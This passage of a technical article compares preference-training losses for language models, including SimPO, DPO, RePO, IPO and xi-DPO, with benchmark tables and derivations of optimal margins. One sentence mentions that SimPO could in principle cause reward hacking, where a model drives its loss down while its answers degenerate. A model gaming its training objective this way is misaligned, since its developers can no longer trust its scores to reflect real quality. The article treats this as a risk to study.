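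A target on the average also doesn't specify which tokens must change. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses start with the same average log probability, and the rejected response has ten tokens. Training can create a lead of 0.5 nats per token by lowering the rejected response's total log probability by 5 nats, which it can do by making a single token about 150 times less likely.

### Benchmark results from 2024

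In the two Base settings, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained models on public conversations and then trained them on UltraFeedback's existing pairs. In the Instruct settings, they started from the released chat models and built new pairs. Each model wrote five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and a small ranking model, PairRM, picked the best and the worst. All preference training lasted one epoch.

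The methods' scores differed clearly on two benchmarks. In AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo chooses between the trained model's answer and its own, and the length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. Arena-Hard compares the trained model's answers to 500 technical questions with those of an older GPT-4, without that correction. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, then the Arena-Hard win rate, in percent.

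| Setting | Before preference training | SLiC-HF | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 8.4 / 1.3 | 10.9 / 7.3 | 15.1 / 10.4 | 21.5 / 16.6 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 17.1 / 12.6 | 24.1 / 18.9 | 26.8 / 16.3 | 32.1 / 21.0 |
| Llama-3-Base | 6.2 / 3.3 | 12.3 / 6.0 | 18.2 / 15.9 | 22.0 / 23.4 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 26.0 / 22.3 | 26.9 / 26.2 | 40.3 / 32.6 | 44.7 / 33.8 |

(For SLiC-HF on Llama-3-Base, the paper's appendix has 12.1 and 10.3.)

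SimPO led both other methods in every setting, by 3.8 to 6.4 points over DPO on the length-controlled measure. The models are small and now old, and a single language model judged both benchmarks. Meng and colleagues also trained Google's Gemma 2 9B with SimPO and entered it in Chatbot Arena, where human users vote on anonymous answers. It ranked 25th, and the original model ranked 36th. They did not enter a DPO version, so the votes show that SimPO improved the model but not that it beat DPO.

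The large gap between SimPO and SLiC-HF is weak evidence against hinges, because the two losses differ in almost every other way. The SLiC-HF runs used summed log-probabilities, with thresholds of 0.1 to 2 nats for the whole response, which are tiny for long chat answers. They also included a supervised term on the chosen response. When Meng and colleagues added such a term to SimPO in a later Llama-3-Instruct run, the length-controlled win rate fell from 53.7% to 41.4%, so the supervised term may explain much of SLiC-HF's deficit.

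That later run used a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, to rank the responses. The better labels also helped DPO, and SimPO's advantage became less clear. Both methods had a raw win rate of 47.5%, and SimPO led only after the length correction, by 53.7% to 48.2%, because its answers were about 11% shorter.

A separate comparison in *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) found a similar result for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained on pairs built in the same way. After one epoch, SimPO led DPO by 48.0% to 38.0% on the length-controlled measure. After three epochs and further tuning of both methods, the lead narrowed to 48.4% to 43.7%. The raw win rates were then almost equal, and when Llama 3 70B replaced GPT-4 as the judge, DPO had the higher raw rate, 58.2% to 56.5%. SimPO seems to get most of its benefit in the first epoch, so a comparison that stops there overstates its advantage over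 DPO.

### Separating the average score from the target

Meng and colleagues removed length normalization and the target margin from SimPO one at a time to find out which part matters. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Loss | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| SimPO without length normalization | 11.9% | 19.1% |
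| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| DPO with length normalization | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| DPO with a target | 15.2% | 23.0% |

Removing length normalization hurt performance the most. The model then produced long, repetitive text, and in Mistral-Base its AlpacaEval answers grew by about a quarter. In Mistral-Instruct they became 6% shorter, but the win rate still fell by 13 points, so length alone can't explain the loss of quality. Scale may be another factor, because a β suited to averages is hundreds of times too large for sums over long responses. Unless β was retuned, most gradient weights would have been close to 0 or 1 from the start of training.

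The target helps less consistently. It added 4.7 points in Mistral-Base, where γ was 1.6, but 1.2 points in Mistral-Instruct, where γ was 0.3. The smaller gain is about the size of the benchmark's sampling error. SimPO without a target still beat DPO in both settings.

Adding length normalization to DPO gave mixed results. It nearly closed the gap with SimPO in Mistral-Base, where the preference pairs had a strong length bias, but hurt performance in Mistral-Instruct, where the chosen and rejected responses had similar lengths. In the RainbowPO experiments by Zhao, Winata and colleagues, it raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 41.9% to 44.3% and shortened the answers by a tenth. Adding a target margin did not help DPO in either study, and in the RainbowPO experiments performance declined steadily as the margin γ rose.

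The DPO loss suggests why. Moving the reference model's terms to the end gives

−log σ(β log π(y⁺ | x) − β log π(y⁻ | x) − γ_ref), with γ_ref = β [log π_ref(y⁺ | x) − log π_ref(y⁻ | x)]

DPO already subtracts a target from the policy's margin in raw log-probability. This target is the reference model's margin, so it differs for each pair. Adding γ raises the target above the reference model's margin. Zhao, Winata and colleagues interpret SimPO's γ as the margin of an imaginary reference model that prefers every chosen response by the same amount per token. They mixed this constant margin with the real reference model's margin. With length normalization, a mixture worked better than either alone and raised the win rate from 44.3% to 47.5%.

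A constant target also changes which pairs training concentrates on. Under DPO, a pair that the reference model ranks correctly by a wide margin has a high γ_ref, and a pair that it ranks wrongly has a negative one, so the target improvement over the reference model is the same for both. SimPO instead sets the same final gap for every pair, so it concentrates on those that the model ranks wrongly. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that reference margins are smaller for easy examples and larger for hard ones, but the formula gives the reverse if "easy" means that the reference model already ranks the pair correctly. They also find that reference margins stay within a fairly narrow range during DPO training and take this as support for a fixed substitute. But they plot batch averages, which can hide a wide spread among individual pairs.

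### Raising the target

Raising γ in SimPO increases the pressure on each pair throughout training, which affects both the training measure and the text the model writes. If γ were a hard cutoff, raising it would mainly delay the point at which a pair stops contributing to the loss.

Meng and colleagues trained Mistral-Base with a range of target margins γ. As γ rose, the model ranked more held-out pairs correctly by average log-probability, but the length-controlled win rate rose at first and then fell. The margins also spread over a wider range, and the average log-probability of the chosen responses went down. That log-probability can fall because the loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores.

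This is the same pattern as over-optimization, but it comes from a stronger push rather than longer training. Models that ranked held-out pairs better did not always give better answers. Meng and colleagues suspect a trade-off between fitting the preferences closely and keeping the model's probabilities well calibrated, but they did not test this.

How much harm a high target does seems to depend on the learning rate. Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia 1B, a small open model, on the TL;DR summaries with targets γ from 0 to 2. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which works for DPO, every run over-optimized, including the one with γ = 0. Response probabilities fell steeply, and larger targets made the problem worse. At 2 × 10⁻⁷, SimPO did much better and a suitable target improved the summaries. These were single runs of a weak model, but they make it doubtful that any γ can compensate for updates that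 are too large.

The best target also depends on the data. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *ξ-DPO* that training Pythia 2.8B on pairs with similar scores gave a win rate of 3.2% at γ = 6 and 49.5% at γ = 1, while training on pairs with widely separated scores gave about 30% at both. The comparison exaggerates the role of the data, because β was 2 for the first kind of pair and 10 for the second, so a γ of 6 meant 3 nats per token for the first and 0.6 for the second. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) sets γ for each pair from a running record of recent margins. The loss remains logistic with any of these choices, and when judges disagree about a pair, γ also shifts the margin that minimizes the expected loss.

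### Training without a reference model

SimPO drops the reference model, and with it the KL penalty from which DPO is derived. Meng and colleagues argue that three practical conditions still keep the model from drifting too far: a small learning rate, preference data that covers many subjects and tasks, and large language models' ability to learn from new data while retaining prior knowledge.

Meng and colleagues support this by measuring KL divergence from the starting model on held-out chosen responses. It stayed fairly small under SimPO, and a larger β reduced it, though by less than in DPO. In Mistral-Base, a smaller β gave better answers despite greater divergence, and they suggest that staying close to a weak starting model may not be worth much. The measurement is limited because it uses given responses, while SLiC-HF's drift toward longer summaries appeared in text the model wrote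 itself.

Meng and colleagues also warn that SimPO could in principle lead to reward hacking, where a model reaches a low loss while its answers degenerate. They saw no such collapse in properly tuned runs, but other skills did decline. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Llama-3-Instruct fell from 68.7% to 50.7% after SimPO. It fell to 49.8% after DPO, so including a reference model in the loss did not prevent the drop. With SLiC-HF it scored 66.6%, probably helped by the method's supervised term, though SLiC-HF improved the chat answers far less.

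In later runs, Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-Instruct with SimPO at several learning rates, using the ArmoRM labels and a different GSM8K format. These runs separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the loss.

| Learning rate | Length-controlled win rate | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0% | 78.5% |
| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8% | 77.9% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6% | 77.0% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 53.7% | 57.4% |

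With the same loss, halving the learning rate prevented nearly all of the damage to mathematics but lowered the chat benchmark score by nine points. Gemma 2 did not show this trade-off. Its GSM8K score stayed between 87% and 89% at every learning rate tested, with a chat win rate above 70%. The argument for training without a KL penalty therefore holds for some models and learning rates, but the loss does not prevent the damage when the argument fails.

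## Losses with a hard cutoff or a two-sided target

SimPO's target shifts the logistic curve, so a pair beyond the target still has a small effect on the model. Other losses give each pair a definite end point, either with a hard cutoff, where the pair stops contributing once its margin is large enough, or with a two-sided target, where the loss also narrows the margin if it goes too far. These losses measure the margin differently, so a setting that works in one can put the end point somewhere very different in another.

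### RePO: a hinge on SimPO's score

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, kept SimPO's score, the average log-probability per token, and replaced its logistic curve with a hinge. The name comes from ReLU, the function max(0, z). The loss for one pair is

L = max(0, γ − M), with M = log π(y⁺ | x)/|y⁺| − log π(y⁻ | x)/|y⁻|

RePO has no β. Its threshold γ is in nats per token and corresponds to γ/β in SimPO. Wu and colleagues tune the threshold between 0 and 1. The gradient has the same direction as SimPO's, with a weight of 1 if M is below γ and 0 otherwise. Unlike SLiC-HF, RePO has no supervised term, so a pair past the cutoff adds nothing to the update.

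Wu and colleagues describe RePO as the limit of SimPO as β grows while the target per token stays fixed. SimPO's weight, σ(β(γ − M)) in RePO's notation, approaches 1 below the target and 0 above it. They state in a lemma that the whole gradient converges to RePO's, but SimPO's gradient also has a factor of β in front, so it grows without bound for every pair below the target and converges only when divided by β. This makes little difference in practice because, as they point out, the Adam optimizer normalizes the size of the gradient.

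The table shows how quickly the weights converge for a target of 0.4 nats per token.

| Margin M | SimPO, β = 2 | SimPO, β = 10 | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.018 | 0 |

SimPO's target barely separates the pairs at β = 2, but by β = 10 the loss is already close to a hard cutoff. When Wu and colleagues trained SimPO with a fixed target per token and β at 1, 3, 5 and 10, its scores rose with β and levelled off near RePO's. SimPO seems to benefit from weights that drop sharply around the target, and removing the remaining gradient beyond it changes little.

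### How many pairs the cutoff removes

In a run of 467 steps with γ = 0.4, the share of pairs past the cutoff rose from 48% at step 200 to 58% at step 400. Without a reference model, the margins don't start at zero, so some pairs are past the cutoff before training starts.

Training lasts one epoch, as in SimPO's experiments, so it uses each pair only once. A pair that is already past the cutoff at that point never contributes, even if updates on other pairs moved it there.

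Wu and colleagues conclude that RePO gets its best performance from a smaller, more informative half of the data. A developer couldn't necessarily discard the rest in advance, because the selection depends on the state of the model at each step. Training also requires running every pair through the model to determine which side of the cutoff the pair is on.

They also tried changing γ during the epoch. Lowering it gradually from 1.0 to 0.2 improved the results. Schedules that kept it high throughout (1.0 to 0.8) or low throughout (0 to 0.2) did worse. They attribute this to the model needing strong updates early and protection from overfitting later.

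### RePO's benchmark results

Wu and colleagues used SimPO's datasets and benchmarks. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, then the win rate on Arena-Hard, both in percent.

| Setting | Before preference training | DPO | SimPO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Instruct | 24.0 / 22.4 | 40.2 / 31.2 | 43.8 / 32.6 | 46.7 / 33.3 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 19.0 / 12.9 | 20.3 / 13.4 | 30.2 / 20.1 | 30.4 / 20.3 |
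| Llama-3-Instruct, ArmoRM labels | 24.0 / 22.4 | 48.2 / 35.2 | 55.6 / 33.6 | 57.7 / 35.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ArmoRM labels | 48.7 / 42.1 | 70.4 / 58.8 | 72.4 / 57.8 | 73.6 / 59.1 |

RePO beats SimPO in all eight comparisons, but only by 0.2 to 2.9 points on the length-controlled measure and 0.2 to 1.6 on Arena-Hard. It beats DPO by 3.2 to 10.1 points on the length-controlled measure. On Arena-Hard, RePO and DPO score almost the same in the two settings with ArmoRM labels.

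Scores for the same method can differ between papers by more than RePO's lead over SimPO. In the Mistral-Instruct setting, DPO scored 20.3% in the RePO paper and 26.8% in the SimPO paper. RePO's clearest advantage is therefore that it is easier to tune, with one setting instead of two. With γ fixed at 0.5, it did about as well as SimPO on three models.

The results also suggest that the hinge itself does not cause SLiC-HF's low scores. SLiC-HF and RePO both use a hinge, but on Llama-3-Instruct with the ArmoRM labels, SLiC-HF reached 33.9% and RePO reached 57.7%.

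### RePO++: logistic weights below the cutoff

RePO gives every active pair the same weight, whether the model ranks it badly wrong or almost right by enough. Wu and colleagues' second loss, RePO++, restores SimPO's logistic weighting for those pairs:

L = −log σ(min(0, β(M − γ)))

Past the cutoff, the loss is constant at log 2 (about 0.69), so its gradient is zero. Below the cutoff, the weight is σ(β(γ − M)), as in SimPO. It stays between 0.5 and 1 there, then drops from 0.5 to zero at the cutoff. The worst-ranked pair therefore counts at most twice as much as one just below the cutoff, and RePO++ is more similar to RePO than it looks from its formula.

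Both cutoffs also work with DPO's reference-relative margin in place of SimPO's average. The cells in this table give the length-controlled, raw and Arena-Hard win rates, with ArmoRM labels throughout.

| Loss | Llama-3-Instruct | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 48.2 / 47.5 / 35.2 | 70.4 / 66.9 / 58.8 |
| DPO with RePO's hinge | 50.3 / 51.8 / 38.2 | 73.8 / 71.0 / 64.2 |
| DPO with RePO++ | 50.8 / 52.2 / 37.2 | 71.8 / 69.5 / 65.7 |
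| SimPO | 55.6 / 49.6 / 33.6 | 72.4 / 65.0 / 57.8 |
| RePO | 57.7 / 51.1 / 35.2 | 73.6 / 66.6 / 59.1 |
| SimPO with RePO++ | 56.1 / 50.1 / 35.9 | 74.1 / 66.5 / 59.8 |

Every version with a cutoff beats the original loss on every measure. The gains are largest for DPO, at up to 6.9 points on Arena-Hard. Longer answers may account for some of DPO's gain, because the hinge raised its raw win rate by 4.3 and 4.1 points but its length-controlled win rate by only 2.1 and 3.4. Wu and colleagues say that RePO++ does better in most scenarios, but it beats the plain hinge in only six of the twelve comparisons.

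### The hinge relative to a reference model

A hinge on DPO's margin is older than RePO. Liu and colleagues used one in 2023 as part of RSO, a method that also selects which responses to train on. The documentation page PyTorch's *torchtune.rlhf.loss.RSOLoss* quotes their description of the loss as the support-vector-machine counterpart of DPO. TRL offers it as a loss option, and Hugging Face's *Training customization*, a page of TRL's current documentation, includes code for it:

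L = max(0, 1 − βD)

D is the margin in summed log-probability relative to the reference model, before scaling. The loss reaches zero when βD = 1, so the threshold is 1/β nats. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* describes β in this option as the reciprocal of the margin. The default β = 0.1 puts the threshold at 10 nats, and β = 0.01 puts it at 100 nats.

The loss can also be written as β · max(0, 1/β − D). Lowering β raises the threshold and shrinks the gradient by the same factor, but Adam largely cancels the change in gradient size. In the hinge loss, β sets the value of D at which the gradient becomes zero, whereas in DPO it sets how gradually a pair's weight fades. At β = 0.1, the hinge gradient becomes zero at 10 nats, where the DPO weight is still 0.27.

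That matters when a developer switches losses without changing β. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* lists published settings for other losses, some with β = 0.1 and others with β = 0.01. Those two values would put the hinge's threshold at very different distances.

For two 200-token responses, a margin of 10 nats requires raising the probability of each token in the chosen response by about 2.5% and lowering the probability of each token in the rejected one by about the same percentage. A margin of 100 nats requires raising them by about 28% and lowering them by about 22%, which is a substantial change in the model.

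Even a 10-nat threshold is large for short answers. In the earlier example, the reference model gave each of the four tokens in "It is Canberra." a probability of 0.4, for a summed log-probability of −3.67. This answer can gain at most 3.67 nats, which would bring its probability to 1. The other 6.33 nats must come from lowering the probability of "Sydney." from 0.25 to about 0.0004. With a threshold of 100 nats, that probability would have to fall below 10⁻⁴², so the pair would effectively never reach the cutoff.

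### When a threshold leaves nothing to learn

A threshold can also be so low that pairs pass it before training begins. In the blog post *Continued musing on DPO*, Cho analysed a hinge loss that is zero once the trained model's margin reaches κR, where R is the reference model's margin in summed log-probability and κ is a multiplier (written γ/β in the post).

Training usually starts from the reference model, so the trained model's margin is initially R. Whether a pair is active at that point depends on κ and on whether the reference model already ranks the pair correctly.

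| κ | Correctly ranked pair, R = 5 | Wrongly ranked pair, R = −5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Threshold 0, inactive | Threshold 0, active |
| 1 | Threshold 5, inactive | Threshold −5, inactive |
| 2 | Threshold 10, active | Threshold −10, inactive |

At κ = 1, which corresponds to DPO's margin, every pair starts at its threshold, so the model has almost nothing to learn. At κ = 2, training widens the margins of pairs the model already ranks correctly and ignores the ones it ranks wrongly. Training starts with the wrongly ranked pairs only when κ is below 1, as at κ = 0.

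TRL's hinge avoids this problem by adding a constant. Its threshold on the trained model's own margin is R + 1/β, so every pair starts training 1/β nats below that threshold.

At a margin of zero, the original DPO loss, which is logistic, equals 0.69 and has a gradient weight of one half. This contradicts Cho's suggestion that it would also start close to zero and produce little learning. DPO can therefore use a target of zero improvement over the reference model, whereas a hinge needs a positive threshold.

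### A separate cutoff for each response

A threshold on the margin leaves open how much of the change comes from each response. Yao, Yuan and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints*, instead gave each response its own hinge. They call the loss APO-hinge-zero because it modifies APO-zero, an existing loss that pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down separately. If r⁺ and r⁻ are the changes in the two log-probabilities relative to the reference model, the loss is

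L = max(0, 1 − βr⁺) + max(0, 1 + βr⁻)

At β = 0.1, the chosen response stops contributing to the loss once its log-probability has risen by 10 nats, and the rejected response stops once its log-probability has fallen by 10. (The paper's formula applies β twice, which would put both cutoffs at 100 nats.) A large fall in the rejected response's log-probability can't make up for a chosen response whose log-probability hasn't risen. But a short chosen answer may be unable to gain 10 nats. The answer "It is Canberra." can gain only 3.67 nats, so its half of the loss would never reach zero.

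Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for three epochs. They used GPT-4 Turbo to compare its answers with those of an old OpenAI model on the 805 questions in the first version of AlpacaEval.

| Training | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 16.4% |
| DPO | 34.4% | 15.0% |
| DPO with a hinge | 34.6% | 16.4% |
| APO-zero | 34.0% | 15.7% |
| APO-hinge-zero | 36.0% | 17.1% |
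| APO-hinge-zero with a smooth curve | 34.1% | 12.7% |

The standard deviation of each win rate is about 1.7 points, so the gain of 2.0 points over APO-zero could be due to chance. After length correction, APO-hinge-zero is only 0.7 points ahead of the untrained model.

The cutoffs can't explain much of the gain. Yao and colleagues report that the log-probabilities rarely reached them, even late in training, so most responses kept their full weight throughout. But with β at 1.0 or more, many responses reached the cutoff after a few iterations and training stalled.

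The smooth version in the last row replaces each hinge with log(1 + eᶻ), which turns it into a shifted logistic loss like SimPO's. Yao and colleagues take its weaker results as a sign that the hard threshold is essential, but they also say they set β too high for that run.

They also tested a loss that resembles RePO++ applied to DPO. It subtracts a constant from the logistic loss and cuts the result off at zero. It scored below the untrained model, at 31.1% and 13.9%. Adding a hard cutoff to a logistic loss therefore doesn't reliably help, though this experiment used a much smaller model than Wu and colleagues did.

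### IPO: a squared loss with a finite target

All the hinges so far leave a margin alone once it is large enough. IPO (Identity Preference Optimization), which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed along with their criticism of DPO, gives the margin a best value and penalizes any distance from it:

L = (D − 1/(2τ))²

D is again the margin in summed log-probability relative to the reference model, and τ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from that model. The target is 5 nats at τ = 0.1 and 50 nats at τ = 0.01.

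The target is finite because IPO maximizes the probability that a judge prefers the model's response, minus τ times the divergence from the reference model. The best model for this objective has D = (p⁺ − p⁻)/τ, where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that a judge prefers each response to a typical alternative. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, D can't exceed 1/τ. DPO has no such limit because it starts from hidden scores, which can differ by any amount.

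The loss for a labelled pair averages two squared errors, one with a target of 1/τ for the pair in its labelled order and one with a target of zero for the pair in reverse. This average is lowest at 1/(2τ), so that is the loss's target for the pair.

Software can hide these differences in scale. Training code from the chip maker Cerebras uses the same β for the logistic, hinge and squared losses, and in TRL β also sets IPO's τ. With β left at 0.1, changing one option switches between a logistic loss with no end point, a hinge loss with a threshold of 10 nats and a squared loss with a target of 5 nats.

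### One pair past its target

This table compares how the three loss shapes treat an overshoot. The margin is measured in average log-probability, with a target of 0.5 nats per token. One pair's margin starts at 0.3, and updates on other pairs then raise it to 0.8. The push is the rate at which each loss falls as the margin grows, without the common factor β. A negative push narrows the margin. The last column assumes that a push of 1 moves the margin by 0.25 in one step and that no other pair affects the margin.

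| Loss | Push at 0.3 | Push at 0.8 | Margin one step later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | +1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Shifted logistic, β = 10 | +0.88 | +0.05 | 0.81 |
| Squared | +0.4 | −0.6 | 0.65 |

The hinge leaves the overshoot unchanged, the shifted logistic loss increases it slightly, and the squared loss halves it. After a few more steps, the squared loss would bring the margin close to 0.5.

Unlike a hinge, a two-sided target thus limits how much other pairs can affect this one. But when the squared loss narrows the margin, it lowers the probability of the preferred response and raises that of the rejected one.

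The squared loss also pushes harder on pairs far below the target. At a margin of −2, its push is 5, while the hinge's is still 1 and the logistic loss's is almost 1. If a pair is that far below because someone mislabelled it, the squared loss gives the error five times as much influence as the hinge does.

### ξ-DPO: a squared loss that barely pulls back

Fan and colleagues derived a squared loss from SimPO, (βM − γ)², which penalizes the squared distance between the gap inside SimPO's logistic curve and the target, with γ in SimPO's original scale. Following IPO, they call this an equivalent transformation. Both losses fall as a pair's margin widens toward the target, but above the target SimPO's loss keeps falling while the squared loss rises.

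ξ-DPO then replaces the difference in average log-probability with a ratio, which removes β:

m = (a⁺ − a⁻) / |a⁺ + a⁻|

a⁺ and a⁻ are the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. The ratio always lies between −1 and 1. Training treats the denominator as a constant when computing the gradient. For the two answers about Australia's capital, the averages were −0.693 and −0.916, so m is 0.14.

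The target ξ applies to this ratio. At ξ = 0.35, the rejected response's average must be about 2.1 times as far below zero as the chosen one's. If the chosen response averages −0.2, a gap of 0.22 nats per token is enough, but if it averages −1, the gap must be 1.08. The required gap therefore grows as the chosen response becomes less predictable under the model.

A plain squared loss on this ratio would pull back every pair above ξ. Fan and colleagues consider this undesirable because the model already handles those pairs well. Their final loss is

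L = [φ(ξ − m)]²

where φ is a leaky ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small constant. The constant enters the gradient twice, so with the common value of 0.01 the pull-back is 10,000 times weaker than in the plain squared loss. In effect, ξ-DPO has a one-sided cutoff, with a push that fades steadily as a pair approaches it.

Fan and colleagues tested the pull-back directly on Llama-3-Instruct with the ArmoRM labels.

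| Loss above ξ | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak pull-back (leaky ReLU) | 57.5% | 50.5% |
| No pull-back (ReLU) | 57.2% | 50.3% |
| Full pull-back (plain squared loss) | 21.7% | 18.5% |

With the full pull-back, the model scored below the 24.0% and 23.6% it had reached before preference training. This effect is surprisingly large, since only about 5% of the pairs started above ξ. The weak pull-back made no clear difference compared with none.

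A two-sided target can still improve a model, as IPO did in all four of Wu and colleagues' settings. Its length-controlled win rates were 35.9%, 22.3%, 40.6% and 62.6%, in the order of the RePO table, and it beat DPO on Mistral. IPO measures the margin relative to the reference model, so every pair starts at zero, below its target. The plain squared loss has no reference model, so some correctly ranked pairs start above the target, and the loss narrows their margins from the first step.

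ξ also has to suit the data. Fan and colleagues set it from the distribution of m before training, at the 95th percentile for data labelled by a strong reward model and at the 99.9th for data labelled by a weaker one. Nearly every pair is therefore active at first, whereas RePO's cutoff excludes about half of them by the middle of training.

Results changed little between the 90th and 95th percentiles on the Llama-3 data with ArmoRM labels. At the 99.9th percentile, the length-controlled win rate fell to 19.2% and the model began to repeat itself. Yet the 99.9th percentile worked well for the same model with the weaker labels, giving ξ = 0.90 and a win rate of 47.1%.

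With these settings, ξ-DPO beat SimPO by 1.9 to 3.3 points on the length-controlled measure across the four comparisons. The two scored almost the same on writing database queries, which can be checked by running them. ξ-DPO answered 69.0% correctly and SimPO 68.7%, up from 51.0% before preference training.

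## What margin each loss aims at when people disagree

When a pair has a single label, a hinge or squared loss stops pushing the margin once it reaches a set target. When raters disagree, some labels can favor one response and some the other, which pushes the margin in opposite directions. The margin at which these pushes balance depends on the loss and, for most losses, on the share of raters who prefer each response.

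### Deriving the best margin

Suppose a share p of raters prefers response A to response B, with p above one half. Let m be the margin of A over B in whichever score the loss uses, after any scaling by β. A label for A costs φ(m), where φ is the loss, and a label for B costs φ(−m). The expected loss is

p φ(m) + (1 − p) φ(−m)

*Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) uses the same expression to analyse classifiers. If the model can set this pair's margin freely, the best margin is the m that minimizes this expression.

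For the logistic loss, the derivative is zero when pσ(−m) = (1 − p)σ(m). This gives σ(m) = p, or m = log(p/(1 − p)), so the model's implied probability matches the raters' split.

When the margin m is between −δ and δ, raising it lowers the expected hinge loss at a rate of p through the labels for A and raises it at a rate of 1 − p through the labels for B. A larger margin therefore lowers the expected loss whenever p is above one half. Beyond δ, the labels for A add no loss, but the loss from the labels for B keeps rising. The minimum is therefore exactly δ for every p above one half and below 1. At p = 1 there are no labels for B, and every margin from δ up is equally good.

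A squared loss with target t is minimized at the margin m = (2p − 1)t, which solves p(m − t) + (1 − p)(m + t) = 0.

For the logistic loss shifted by γ, as in SimPO, the pulls balance when pσ(γ − m) = (1 − p)σ(γ + m). With u = eᵐ and o = p/(1 − p), this becomes

u² − (o − 1)e^γ u − o = 0

The positive root gives m = log u. The table sets δ, t and γ to 1.

| Loss | p = 0.51 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 | p = 1 |
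|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.04 | 0.41 | 2.20 | unbounded |
| Shifted logistic | 0.07 | 0.73 | 3.10 | unbounded |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 1 | anything from 1 up |
| Squared | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |

ETH Zurich's *Population minimizers of different loss functions* lists the same results for the logistic, hinge and squared losses, and notes that the logistic and squared losses yield estimates of p. The hinge loss yields only the majority's choice.

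### Near-ties and strong preferences

A fixed threshold limits the margin on pairs where everyone agrees, but it also gives a 51–49 split in favor of response A over response B the same target margin as a 90–10 split. With SLiC-HF's threshold of 1 nat, and ignoring its supervised term, the expected loss is lowest in both cases when A is 2.7 times as probable as B. A then has 73% of their combined probability, which overstates the 51–49 preference and understates the 90–10 one.

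A small sample of raters can also reverse the hinge's best margin. If five people judge a pair on which the population favours A by 51 to 49, there is about a 48% chance that most of them will favour B, which makes the best margin −δ. With the squared loss, a 3–2 vote moves the best margin only to 0.2t or −0.2t.

SimPO's shift widens the best margin but still gives stronger preferences wider margins. Near a tie, it multiplies the logistic loss's best margin by about (1 + e^γ)/2, which is 1.86 at γ = 1. For strong preferences it adds nearly γ. The difference between weak and strong preferences shrinks as β grows with the target per token held fixed, because SimPO then approaches RePO's hinge. For a target of 0.4 nats per token, the best margins in average log-probability are:

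| Loss | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO, β = 2 | 0.32 | 1.45 |
| SimPO, β = 10 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| RePO | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Raising β improved SimPO's scores in experiments by Wu and colleagues. It also makes SimPO's best margins depend less on how strongly people agree.

The hinge treats all contested pairs alike because its slope is constant, not because it has a hard cutoff. The truncated squared loss, max(0, δ − m)², is also zero beyond δ, but between −δ and δ it equals the squared loss, so its best margin for a contested pair is (2p − 1)δ. RePO++'s best margin is also smaller for weak preferences than for stronger ones. It is the shifted logistic loss's best margin or the cutoff, whichever is smaller, which comes to 0.07, 0.73 and 1 for the three contested splits in the first table.

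### When each pair has one label

When each pair has only one label, the last column of the first table applies to every pair, no matter how raters would have split. The squared loss then loses its advantage over the hinge, because its best margin is t for both near-ties and strong preferences.

The raters' split can still affect training through similar pairs. Suppose 60% of raters prefer formal answers to casual ones, and a dataset has 100 such pairs with one label each. About 60 labels will favour the formal answer and 40 the casual one. A model that can't distinguish the pairs must give them all the same margin, so the p = 0.6 column applies and the best margin is δ for the hinge and 0.2t for the squared loss. A model that memorizes every label can instead reach a margin of δ in favour of the labelled answer on every pair.

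During the first epoch, the model trains on each label for the first time, so it can't have memorized it. Its average update over similar pairs therefore reflects how the raters split. Later epochs repeat the same labels, so the model can more easily fit the minority's labels individually.

### Preference losses as stand-ins for classification error

Generalized Preference Optimization (GPO), Tang and colleagues' framework, treats a preference pair as a classification problem in which the model predicts the winner. The 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, measures this directly but is flat on both sides of its step, so it provides no gradient. GPO replaces it with a smoother or sloped function f(βD), where D is the margin in summed log-probability relative to the reference model.

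DPO corresponds to a logistic function, SLiC without its supervised term to a hinge function, and IPO to a squared function. Tang and colleagues add the exponential, truncated squared and Savage losses from the classification literature. They describe the whole family as convex, but the Savage loss, 1/(1 + eᶻ)², is not. If f is convex, differentiable and slopes downwards at zero, the best margin has the same sign as the majority preference. The losses in the first table likewise all favour A and differ only in the size of the margin.

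Tang and colleagues also use f to explain how these losses keep a model near its reference. For small margins,

f(βD) ≈ f(0) + f′(0)βD + ½f″(0)β²D²

The linear term increases the chosen response's margin over the rejected one, and the quadratic term penalizes movement away from the reference model in either direction. The quadratic term's strength relative to the linear term is β|f″(0)/f′(0)|, which is β for the squared loss and β/2 for the logistic loss. This is why the logistic loss's best margin is about twice the squared loss's at p = 0.51 and p = 0.6. The hinge has no curvature at zero, so it lacks this penalty near the start of training. The penalty applies only to responses in the dataset, while a KL penalty would apply to responses the model generates.

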